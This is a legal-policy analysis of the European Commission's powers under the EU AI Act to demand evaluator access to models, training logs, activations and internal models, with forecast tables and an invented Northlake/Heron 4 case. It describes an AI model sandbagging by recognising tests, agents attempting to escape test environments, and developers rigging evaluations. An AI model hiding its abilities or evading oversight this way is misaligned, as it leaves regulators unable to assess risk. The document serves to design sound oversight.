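Article 92 expressly mentions programming interfaces, so the legal basis for demanding access through them is strong. Ordinary queries are the obvious less intrusive alternative, so the Commission would need a question that it can't answer well with queries. It could ask to fine-tune the model to see whether safety training has hidden a dangerous ability, but it would have a weak case for fine-tuning merely to compare how the model treats men and women on average.

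The burden is mostly engineering work and computing time. Mougan and colleagues would weigh it against the developer's size and consider how far the developer's difficulties are "self-inflicted". Under that approach, the burden would count for little if a rich company had designed its systems so that no outsider could test them.

BSA suggests controlled interface access with audit trails as an alternative to handing over weights, so it would be awkward for its members to call such access disproportionate. BSA also points out that a developer may not own the servers that run its model and may have no right to let officials into them. The developer could usually avoid this problem by running a test version on machines it controls. Officials can download open-weight models themselves, so they don't need the developer's interface for those.

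A demand for this kind of access would probably survive (high confidence). The main safeguard would be to limit what leaves the system so that nobody could reconstruct the weights from the results.

#### In a secure room

Officials would work in a secure room, using their own tools on a machine that holds the weights and has no internet connection. They would leave with only their results, after the developer checked that these contained no weights.

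The regulation's references to "internal access" and "access to model weights" cover this reasonably well. But the AI Act gives officials no power to enter a developer's premises, so the Commission would have to order the developer to provide the room. If the room were in California, Commission officials might also need the US government's consent to work there.

BSA notes that the Code of Practice already accepts on-premise testing and secure hardware as ways to give evaluators access. The developer would therefore probably argue that on-premise testing is unnecessary and offer its interface instead. The Commission would have to explain why it needed more independence, for instance because earlier results from the interface didn't match the model's behaviour in public. If it could, the demand would probably survive. Confidence is medium, because no EU court has considered anything similar.

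#### Taking a copy

A demand for a copy would probably fail the necessity test, because hosted access allows nearly all the same experiments.

The risk of theft makes the demand even harder to justify. BSA cites a 2024 RAND report listing 38 ways to attack model weights. BSA also argues that a forced transfer contradicts the duty to keep weights secure, and that governments with weaker security or hostile aims would make the same demand. That last argument is a good reason for the Commission to hesitate, but judges reviewing an EU decision may give it little weight.

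The Commission would point to its security duties under Article 78, but those may seem too weak to protect something this valuable. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to verify outside experts' security before appointing them. The final regulation requires the Commission to "take into account and assess" whether experts have security protocols, but doesn't require it to appoint only those with good ones.

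We have medium confidence that the demand would fail. A court might accept a transfer if the developer had refused every form of hosted access or had manipulated an earlier test. It would also be more willing to accept one for an old model whose abilities were already widely available.

#### Theft against manipulation

The Commission's best reason for wanting a copy of the model is that a developer can shape what officials see when they use the developer's servers. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI developer could similarly recognise the Commission's queries and send them to a safer version of the model. Uuk (2026) warns in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that developers could monitor the Commission's tests and adapt the model's behaviour.

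Officials can make this harder without taking a copy. They could send the same prompts to the public service and the hosted version and compare the answers. They could also require a cryptographic fingerprint of both versions, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if the weights change, to check that they match. The developer could fake a fingerprint it calculated alone, so officials would want to calculate it themselves in a secure room or on protected hardware.

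With those checks available, theft is the more serious risk. A developer that rigged a test would be committing deliberate fraud, and it would risk a large fine and testimony from its engineers. A thief would need only one weakness in the Commission's systems. Officials could repeat a rigged test once someone exposed it, although by then they might have left a dangerous model on the market. That possibility justifies demanding the secure room, but it doesn't justify creating another copy of the model that could be stolen.

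Switching off the developer's logs involves the same trade-off, and CCIA Europe argues that doing so conflicts with the developer's cybersecurity duty under Article 55. BSA proposes that the Commission and the developer agree on a logging protocol. Because the regulation allows the Commission to disable logs only "to the extent necessary", an order to hide the content of queries would probably survive a legal challenge, but an order to disable every security record probably would not.

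### Training logs

"Training logs" can cover run records, saved versions of a model, incident reports and staff messages. The Commission would need different limits for each.

#### Run records

Raw training logs are "additional information" under Article 91, so the Commission would have to show that it needs them to check compliance.

A developer would probably offer a written summary instead. The Commission could answer that a summary may leave out what officials are looking for, such as a decision to train away alarming passages in the model's reasoning. It could also cite the EU's rules on bank risk models, which Chou and colleagues list, in a comparison of disclosure rules, among those that can extend to the code and data needed to rerun training.

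The request should name one model and one stage of its training. In the example above, the Commission could ask for records from the start of safety training until release that show any changes to the training targets and any alarms from monitoring tools. It wouldn't need years of records about failed computer chips. If the training settings were very sensitive, officials could read them in a virtual data room.

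Handing over training logs is a small burden because the developer only has to copy files it already has. The Meta case suggests that judges would tolerate many irrelevant entries. A focused request would probably survive (high confidence), but a request for "all training logs" with no stated concern would probably fail.

#### Intermediate versions

A saved version is a working model, so Article 92 is a better basis than Article 91 for testing it. The developer could object that Article 92 covers only "the general-purpose AI model concerned", meaning the one on sale. The Commission's 2025 guidelines support a broader reading because they treat all development after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, but they don't bind courts. Uuk asked the Commission to state in the regulation that its powers cover versions without safety measures, but the final text doesn't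 expressly do so.

The Commission should ask for only a few versions of the model, such as the last one before a disputed stage of training and the first one after it. It should test them on the developer's servers, since an early version without safety training could do more harm than the finished model if it leaked. It would also need to explain why testing the finished model with its filters off wouldn't be enough.

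That demand would probably survive if the versions still exist (medium confidence). The Commission ordered X to preserve records under the Digital Services Act, but the AI Act doesn't expressly allow it to order developers to preserve model versions. A developer that deleted them in the ordinary course of business before any request might have done nothing wrong.

#### Incident reports

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The Commission can demand those reports without having to argue that they are necessary. "Serious incident" mostly refers to actual harm, such as a death or major damage to property, so it may not cover an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed.

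The Commission could still ask about such near misses as additional information, because they help show whether the developer assessed the risk properly. It should define the type of event and choose a period that matches the models involved. A request for every attempted escape in the past 18 months by models now on sale would very likely survive, but one for every software fault would be too broad.

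#### Staff messages

Messages can show what a developer knew and when, but they also contain private conversations and unrelated business plans. The Meta case supports searching a few people's messages with terms that officials can trace to earlier evidence.

Suppose a run record shows that someone switched off a monitor on 3 March. The Commission could ask for messages about the monitor that the two engineers responsible and their manager sent each other from mid-February to the end of March. The developer would run the search, and its lawyers could remove privileged material. This request would probably survive a legal challenge. Confidence is medium because judges might apply Article 78's "strictly necessary" limit more strictly than they applied the necessity test to Meta.

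A regulator's demand for an account to browse the whole team's messages would probably fail, because it would resemble an inspection and a narrower search is an obvious alternative.

### Interpretability access

#### Reading the internal state

The regulation expressly covers access to "inspect" a model's system state. For Mougan and colleagues, an evaluation must first give useful information about the risk, so they ask whether it is realistic, sensitive to changes in the model, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.

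Reading activations does well on this test when officials want to know whether a model behaves differently because it recognises an evaluation, or whether it is telling a familiar kind of lie. The case is weaker when they are looking for hidden aims, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that the best black-box tools outperformed tools that read the model's internals. The Commission should try those black-box tools first and record what they leave unresolved. Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap, unobtrusive tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk.

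A demand for activations would probably survive if it were linked to a suitable question (high confidence). The developer already computes the activations, so the burden is mainly recording and exporting them. The Commission could reduce that burden further by asking only for selected layers and specific sets of prompts.

#### Changing the internal state

BSA objects to the word "modify" in the regulation, arguing that Article 92 is "an evaluation power, not an intervention power". It fears that officials could alter a live model. That would be a serious problem if millions of people were using the model, but the Commission can avoid it by modifying only a separate test version.

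Reading a model's internal signals alone can't show whether they affect what the model does, so the Commission would have a good reason to demand access to make temporary changes to a test version. That demand would probably survive (medium confidence). A demand for fine-tuning is slightly less certain to survive because the regulation may not cover it, although the Commission could call it another "appropriate technical means".

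#### Using the developer's own tools

A developer may already have probes or similar tools built for its model. Article 92 refers to technical "tools", and the regulation can extend to any access employees have. CCIA Europe says employee-level access "goes far beyond established standards in similar EU regulations".

That objection is strongest against demands for general access to internal systems. A request for one named tool is much narrower, and using that tool may be less burdensome for everyone than building another. The developer can protect the tool's code by letting officials run the tool without seeing how it works. Such a request would probably survive (medium confidence). Officials should still check the results with a method of their own, since a developer's tool might miss the same problems its staff miss.

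### Does access include building something new?

Article 92 requires developers to provide "access" and doesn't mention creating tools or running experiments. But developers must still do some new work, because the regulation requires them to remove technical constraints on an evaluation, which takes engineering.

The difficult question is how much work the Commission can demand. The Qualcomm case shows that a company may have to process old data to answer a request. *Typke v Commission* (2017), about citizens' access to EU documents, suggests a limit. The Court of Justice held that an institution must supply information it can extract from a database with ordinary search tools, but not information that would take a substantial investment to extract. The comparison is loose because that duty fell on a public body and served transparency, but the distinction would work quite well for AI developers.

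Suppose the Commission asks to read a model's activations. If the developer's software can already record them, connecting that software to a secure interface might take two engineers a week. That work is part of providing access, so a court would probably require it. Training a new tool to translate the activations into concepts might take eight researchers six months, and the tool might not work. A court would probably consider that research and rule that "access" doesn't include it.

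Other laws support this distinction. The UK's Online Safety Act expressly lets Ofcom require companies to perform tests, and the EU's rules on bank models let supervisors tell a bank to run new tests. Lawmakers knew how to write such a duty and didn't put it in Article 92. Mougan and colleagues also count the cost of developing an evaluation as part of its burden, so even a clear duty to create would have to be proportionate.

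A demand that a developer's staff run a test they already have falls between these two examples. Suppose the Commission asks them to repeat last month's pathogen test with the filters off. This might take the staff three days, while officials could need weeks to set up the same test. But if officials can run it themselves through the interface, the developer can argue that they don't need its staff. It is very uncertain whether the demand would survive.

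The Commission can obtain new experiments indirectly. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. If a developer skips a test that the rest of the industry considers standard, the Commission could ask for the results and fine it for not having any. This wouldn't work for a technique that nobody has developed yet.

### Models used only inside the company

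The Act's research exemption mainly protects models that are still in development. A model that staff use every day but the company never sells is harder to classify. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such models.

The argument for coverage that Pistillo finds more persuasive starts from the Act's coverage of AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use in the Union". Under recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a developer that builds its own model into such a system counts as having placed the model on the market. So if a developer's staff in Dublin used a coding assistant built on its unreleased model, the developer would have the same duties as if it had sold the model.

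Developers can also cite Recital 97 in reply, because it excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission could respond that a model that helps build the company's next commercial model is essential to a product. A recital can't override the Act's articles, so neither side can rely on Recital 97 alone.

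A separate exemption covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from product development. A small model that researchers train with a deliberate flaw to study deception could qualify, but a model that improves the developer's commercial training methods probably wouldn't.

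A demand to test an internal model could survive or fail if staff in the EU use the model, and would probably fail if only staff in California use it. Confidence in both forecasts is low. The Commission may sometimes do better to wait for the model's release and then request records of its internal use. Pistillo cites a METR report from early 2026 that put leading internal models about two months ahead of public ones on average, so the wait may be short. Companies that signed the Code of Practice must also describe how they used a model to develop other models. Waiting doesn't help if the company never intends to release the model.

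### Investigating a risk without suspecting a breach

The PNB Banka case suggests that the Commission may test a model for systemic risk without suspecting a breach. If it does, it must give judges another specific basis for deciding whether the test is necessary, such as the risk that the model helps amateurs make a known pathogen. "Systemic risk" alone would be too vague, because almost any test could relate to it.

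In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a case about a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, the EU's lower court held that authorities may act before the science is certain but can't rely on a purely hypothetical risk. Testing a model interferes with a company much less than banning its product, so early signs of danger, such as test results from a similar model, should be enough for the Commission to require hosted testing. Mougan and colleagues add that precaution is a reason to continue an evaluation until officials are reasonably confident in the result.

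Training records are harder to demand, because Article 91 is mainly a power to check compliance. But the Commission can turn many questions about risk into questions about compliance, since Article 55 requires the developer to have assessed systemic risks. To learn whether a model is deceptive, for example, it could ask how the developer investigated deception and request the records that show this. That is a legitimate use of Article 91 if officials really want to check the developer's assessment, but a court could annul a request made only for general research.

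### Verdicts

In the table, high confidence means the legal text or a close precedent clearly supports the forecast, and low confidence means a court could easily disagree. Each verdict assumes the Commission gives specific reasons and, except in the row on internal models, that the model is on sale in the EU.

In the United States, a subpoena for existing run records or incident reports would probably survive a legal challenge, but an order for ongoing access to a model, or for new tools, would probably need a new statute.

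| Demand under the AI Act | Likely result | Confidence | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the weights through the developer's interface | Survives | High | Ordinary queries would answer the question |
| Use of the weights in a secure room | Survives | Medium | No reason to doubt the results from the interface |
| A copy of the weights | Fails | Medium | The developer refused or manipulated hosted access |
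| Disabling all of the developer's logs | Fails, except for the content of queries | Medium | Proof that security records also reveal the tests |
| Run records for one model and stage of training | Survives | High | No stated concern, or no limit on subject |
| Hosted tests of a few intermediate versions | Survives | Medium | The finished model would show the same thing |
| Incident reports, including defined near misses | Survives | High | A request for every fault |
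| A keyword search of a few employees' messages | Survives | Medium | Search terms with no link to earlier evidence |
| An account for browsing staff messages | Fails | Medium | A new power of inspection |
| Reading activations | Survives | High | Black-box tests work as well for that question |
| Changing activations, or fine-tuning a test version | Survives | Medium | Interference with the live service |
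| Use of the developer's existing tools | Survives | Medium | A demand for all internal systems |
| Making staff run an existing test | Uncertain | Low | Whether officials could run it themselves |
| Making staff build new tools | Fails | Medium | A new legal duty, or only minor engineering work |
| Testing a model used only inside the company | Uncertain if staff in the EU use it; otherwise fails | Low | A court ruling on recital 97 |

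## How should a regulator justify a demand so that it holds up in court?

Many demands, such as hosted tests or a focused request for training logs, would probably survive a legal challenge, but only if the Commission explained them well. The closest official accounts of how to do this come from other fields. The European Commission's *Investigative Powers in Practice* (2018) describes how officials draft requests in competition cases. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) explains how the UK's online safety regulator orders companies to run tests. Neither binds an EU court in an AI case, but combined with the case law they suggest a workable procedure.

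The example used here is invented. The developer Northlake, its model Heron 4 and all the facts and figures about them are made up.

### Before asking for access

The Commission should start by naming one risk question, because judges can't decide whether access is necessary without knowing what question it is meant to answer. Suppose Northlake reports that Heron 4 solved only 9 of 60 tasks that involved breaking into a network. Northlake's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that can solve 36. A security company then finds that Heron 4 does much better when such tasks look like routine maintenance, so the model may be holding back when it recognises a test. The Commission's question is whether Heron 4 can solve 36 of the tasks when it isn't holding back.

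Officials should then record what they already know and when they learned it. The European Commission says it must have facts that justify intruding on a company before it sends a request. A dated record shows a court that officials had those facts at the time and didn't invent their reasons after the developer sued. One important fact to record, from Northlake's technical documents, is that a version of Heron 4 saved on 3 March solved 26 tasks, while the version saved on 20 March solved 9.

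Next, officials need to show that they can't answer the question with documents or shallower access. They ask Northlake to explain the drop, and it says that safety training made the model refuse. They then write each task in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and run both through a customer account. Heron 4 solves 10 tasks in the first form and 29 in the second, and refuses none. Northlake objects that the second form contains helpful clues. Officials remove the clues, and the model still solves 27. More queries would make these scores more precise, but they wouldn't rule out that the model is holding back on both forms.

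### Choosing and limiting the access

Ofcom typically uses the power that burdens a company least "without compromising" its own objectives. The Commission should likewise demand the least access that can answer its question, even if that is more than the developer wants to give.

The Commission plans to test Heron 4 in two stages. In the first, Northlake switches off its filters and supplies a version without safety training. If that version solves 36 tasks on average, that settles the question and officials stop. If it doesn't, they move to the second stage and look for a hidden ability by fine-tuning Heron 4 and damping the internal signals linked to recognising when it is being tested.

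Northlake could fairly object that fine-tuning might teach the model to break into networks rather than reveal that it already could. To check this, the Commission would fine-tune the model on examples that don't overlap with the 60 tasks. It would also use its own computers to fine-tune a freely downloadable model on the same examples and see how much they add to that model's ability.

Each limit on the demand needs a reason.

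| What the Commission asks for | Why that much |
|---|---|
| One model, in two versions | The evidence concerns no other model |
| Six evaluators | Three run the tasks, two fine-tune the model and study its activations, and one handles security |
| Six weeks | The first stage takes two weeks and the second takes four |
| 12 fine-tuning runs | Officials use four sets of examples three times each, because a single run can fail by chance |
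| 6,000 chip-hours (one AI chip running for one hour) | The planned tests need this much |
| 18 days of training logs | They cover 3 to 20 March, when the score fell from 26 to 9 |

The six weeks exceed the Code of Practice's usual 20 working days because evaluators will change activations, and Charnock and colleagues recommend a longer period for that work. The regulator needs to request the logs separately under Article 91, to check whether Northlake properly assessed the risk after seeing the earlier score.

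The Commission should also estimate the burden, or the judge will see only the developer's figures. In the first stage, the model attempts 120 prompts ten times each, which takes 2,400 chip-hours at two chip-hours per attempt. The 12 fine-tuning runs take 150 chip-hours each, or 1,800 in total, and another 900 attempts at the tasks take 1,800. At €3 per chip-hour, all 6,000 would cost €18,000, though Northlake's main expense would be staff.

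### Hearing the developer

Ofcom normally sends a company a draft of its demand and invites comments on the wording and deadline. It may skip this step if the company might destroy documents. The Commission should show Northlake the draft terms of access too, since a developer can often point out a less burdensome way to provide the same access.

Deciding how much to reveal about the tests is harder. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic saying that it could have helped an outside evaluator find more if it had known more about the evaluator's methods. But they warn that a developer that knows the methods could improve its score without making the model safer. The Commission should therefore share the type of test and the equipment it needs, but not the tasks.

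Northlake gets ten working days to comment, the minimum if Article 94's hearing right applies. It says that exporting activations from all 80 layers would take five engineers eight weeks. The Commission reduces the demand to six layers, which two engineers can connect in two weeks. Northlake also points out that one proposed expert worked for a competitor eight months ago, and the Commission replaces that expert. If Northlake later calls the demand disproportionate, the Commission can show a judge both changes.

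### A vague first draft

Before adopting the decision, the Commission must consult the AI Board. An official in a hurry might then write this:

> Under the AI Act, the Commission requests access to Northlake's models and related systems to assess systemic risk and compliance. Recent reports raise concerns about advanced models. Northlake shall provide every level of access its employees have, including model weights and training logs, until the evaluation is complete. It shall disable all logging. Access shall begin within five days.

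A court could fault almost every phrase.

| Wording in the draft | Likely objection |
|---|---|
| "Under the AI Act" | It names no article, although Article 92 requires the request to state its legal basis |
| "models and related systems" | Northlake can't tell which models or systems officials may open |
| "systemic risk and compliance" | Almost any test would fit this purpose, so nobody can judge what is necessary |
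| "Recent reports raise concerns" | It gives no facts about Heron 4 and is as vague as the reasons in HeidelbergCement |
| "all levels of access granted to its employees" | It doesn't explain why less access would fail, and it could allow a search of staff messages |
| "until the evaluation is complete" | The demand has no end date |
| "disable all logging" | The 2026 regulation allows this only "to the extent necessary" |
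| "within five days" | The developer may need longer to build the connection |

The draft also fails to mention the fines for refusing access, which Article 92 requires.

### The corrected reasons

> The Commission requests access to Heron 4 under Article 92(3) of the AI Act to investigate a systemic risk under Article 92(1)(b). It seeks to establish whether Heron 4 can solve at least 36 of 60 network-intrusion tasks, the level at which Northlake's own framework requires stronger safeguards. Northlake reported that Heron 4 solved 9 tasks. In the Commission's tests, it solved 10 when the tasks resembled a test and 29 when they resembled ordinary work. It solved 27 after the Commission removed the clues that Northlake had identified. It refused none, so refusals do not explain the difference. If the model were holding back in both forms, further queries could not show what it can do. Northlake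 shall first provide a version without safety training and switch off its filters. If that version solves fewer than 36 tasks on average, Northlake shall allow 12 fine-tuning runs and let evaluators read and change activations in six layers. These methods can reveal abilities that queries miss. Evaluators can use them on Northlake's servers, so the Commission does not request a copy of the weights. Six named evaluators will have access for 30 working days and may use up to 6,000 chip-hours. Access shall begin 15 working days after Northlake receives this decision. If Northlake fails to provide access, the Commission may fine it under Article 101.

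Northlake could still argue that the AI Act doesn't cover fine-tuning, or that the Commission should have tried more prompts first. But it could no longer say that it didn't know what the Commission suspected, and a judge could compare each part of the demand with the question.

### When to widen the access

At the end of the first stage, officials record the scores in a short note and give Northlake three working days to comment. They move to the second stage only if the note shows that the model fell short of 36. The Commission sets this rule in advance so that officials can't change the criterion if they dislike the scores.

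If the second stage also produces scores below 36, officials should report that they found no evidence of the suspected ability but can't rule it out. They shouldn't treat the lack of evidence as a reason to demand more access, because then every negative result would justify a deeper test.

A specific discrepancy would be a better reason to seek access in a secure room. For example, if the hosted model answered the same prompts differently from the public service, officials might suspect that Northlake had supplied the wrong version. Officials would need to make a new decision to seek that access, with its own reasons and another hearing, so that Northlake could challenge it in court.

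### Comparing the safeguards

The safeguards protect different things, so the Commission should choose them by the danger it is trying to reduce.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted access | The weights, which stay on the developer's servers | The developer can watch the tests and has to build the interface |
| Secure room | The weights, and the tests too if officials control the equipment | Travel, slower work and a dedicated machine |
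| Vetted experts | Trade secrets and the independence of the findings | Time for checks, and a smaller choice of people |
| Restricted export of results | The weights and dangerous details, such as working attack code | Officials may be unable to repeat an analysis later |
| Neutral record-keeping | Each side's ability to prove what happened | Another organisation to pay and trust |

US patent courts have experience with secure rooms, because companies in a lawsuit often need to examine each other's code. In *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc.* (2013), a federal court in California made EPL's reviewers read Apple's source code, and take their notes, on an encrypted computer that Apple provided. They couldn't bring phones or recording devices, and the court refused to let them make electronic copies. But AI evaluators should keep their notes on their own computer, since the notes might reveal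 the test questions.

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving experts temporary accounts that close automatically and provide only the access each person's role requires. Under its 2026 regulation, the European Commission can prepare a standing list of experts, which would shorten the delay. The Commission can also dismiss an expert who stops protecting confidential information.

Ofcom expects most companies to send it totals or averages rather than raw data. Northlake could also cap exports from its servers at 20 gigabytes. The weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it would be very hard to smuggle the model out through the results.

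Special hardware may eventually replace some of this trust. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that runs inside a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read. Both sides first check a digital signature showing that the machine runs the agreed software. The developer then uploads its encrypted model and the evaluator uploads encrypted tests, and neither can see what the other uploaded. The machine runs the tests, releases a single overall result and publishes a signed record that links the result to the exact model and tests used.

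Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of a small, 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip without the protection. They expected suitable AI chips to make the method much cheaper, and the technology has since improved. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft already offers a service that runs language models in sealed hardware.

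The design is still vulnerable to physical attack. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that newer sealed hardware runs faster partly because its makers have accepted less resistance to such attacks. If the machine is in the developer's building, the developer is well placed to carry one out. The design also suits a fixed set of questions better than open-ended research, so the Commission could use it for the first stage of the Heron 4 evaluation but would probably need ordinary hosted access for the second.

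### Should officials switch off the developer's logs?

Northlake's logs would record all 60 tasks, so the Commission could no longer rely on those tasks to examine Northlake's next model. But the logs also help Northlake detect theft, and, as Bucknall and colleagues note, a developer may need assurance that evaluators are staying within the agreed limits. Switching off all the logging could also damage the Commission's own case. It lost the French supermarket cases because it hadn't properly recorded its interviews with suppliers. If only the Commission had a record of the tests, Northlake could dispute the scores and nobody independent could settle the dispute.

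A workable order would require Northlake to stop recording prompts, answers and activations for six weeks, only on the machines used for the evaluation. Northlake would still keep security logs of who connected, when, and how much data left. A neutral record-keeper would hold an encrypted copy of everything, which it could open only if both sides agreed or a court ordered it. If a security alarm went off, the record-keeper would tell Northlake within an hour whether the evaluators had caused it. If they hadn't, Northlake could cut the connection.

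This arrangement has three weaknesses. Officials can't easily verify that Northlake has stopped recording the content, and Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic method that would prove it. Northlake can also tell from connection times when a test is running, so the Commission should compare the answers with those from ordinary customer accounts. The regulation also doesn't mention a neutral record-keeper. The Commission could try to appoint one as an independent expert, but the AI Act describes experts as people who carry out evaluations, so getting Northlake's agreement would be safer.

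Even if Northlake refused, the Commission should leave the security records on site, because it can write new test questions after a leak but can't recover stolen weights.

### What a developer should check

A developer that receives a demand should first find out whether it is a binding decision, because a binding decision starts the time limit for a court challenge. It should then check that the decision states everything Article 92 requires and that the Commission consulted the AI Board. If the deadline for responding is too short, the developer must ask for an extension before the deadline expires. Under the European Commission's 2026 regulation, the extension request must give reasons, and officials will consider whether a delay would harm the investigation. In competition cases, the Commission usually allows at least two weeks just to answer questions.

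The developer should next compare each requested item with the stated risk question. In the invented case, Northlake could accept the tests of Heron 4 but object if the Commission also requested logs from January, when nothing relevant had happened. Objecting to a particular item is much more useful than complaining generally about the burden, because the General Court refused to assess Meta's search terms as a whole. The developer should also offer an alternative in writing and explain how it would answer the same question. If the Commission ignores a good alternative, its decision becomes easier to challenge.

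The developer should get specialist advice on whether the demand covers privileged documents, users' personal data or another company's servers, and whether US export rules restrict the access. It should also check the proposed experts for links to competitors and tell the Commission about any concerns over their independence or expertise.

The developer should save an exact copy of the model as soon as the demand arrives. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change considerably during a 20-day evaluation, and an unexplained change could look like tampering. The developer should also appoint one person to deal with the evaluators, and keep the staff who host the test separate from those who train the next model. As Ofcom advises, a senior manager should approve any answers before the developer sends them, and the answers should explain what is missing and where staff looked for it.
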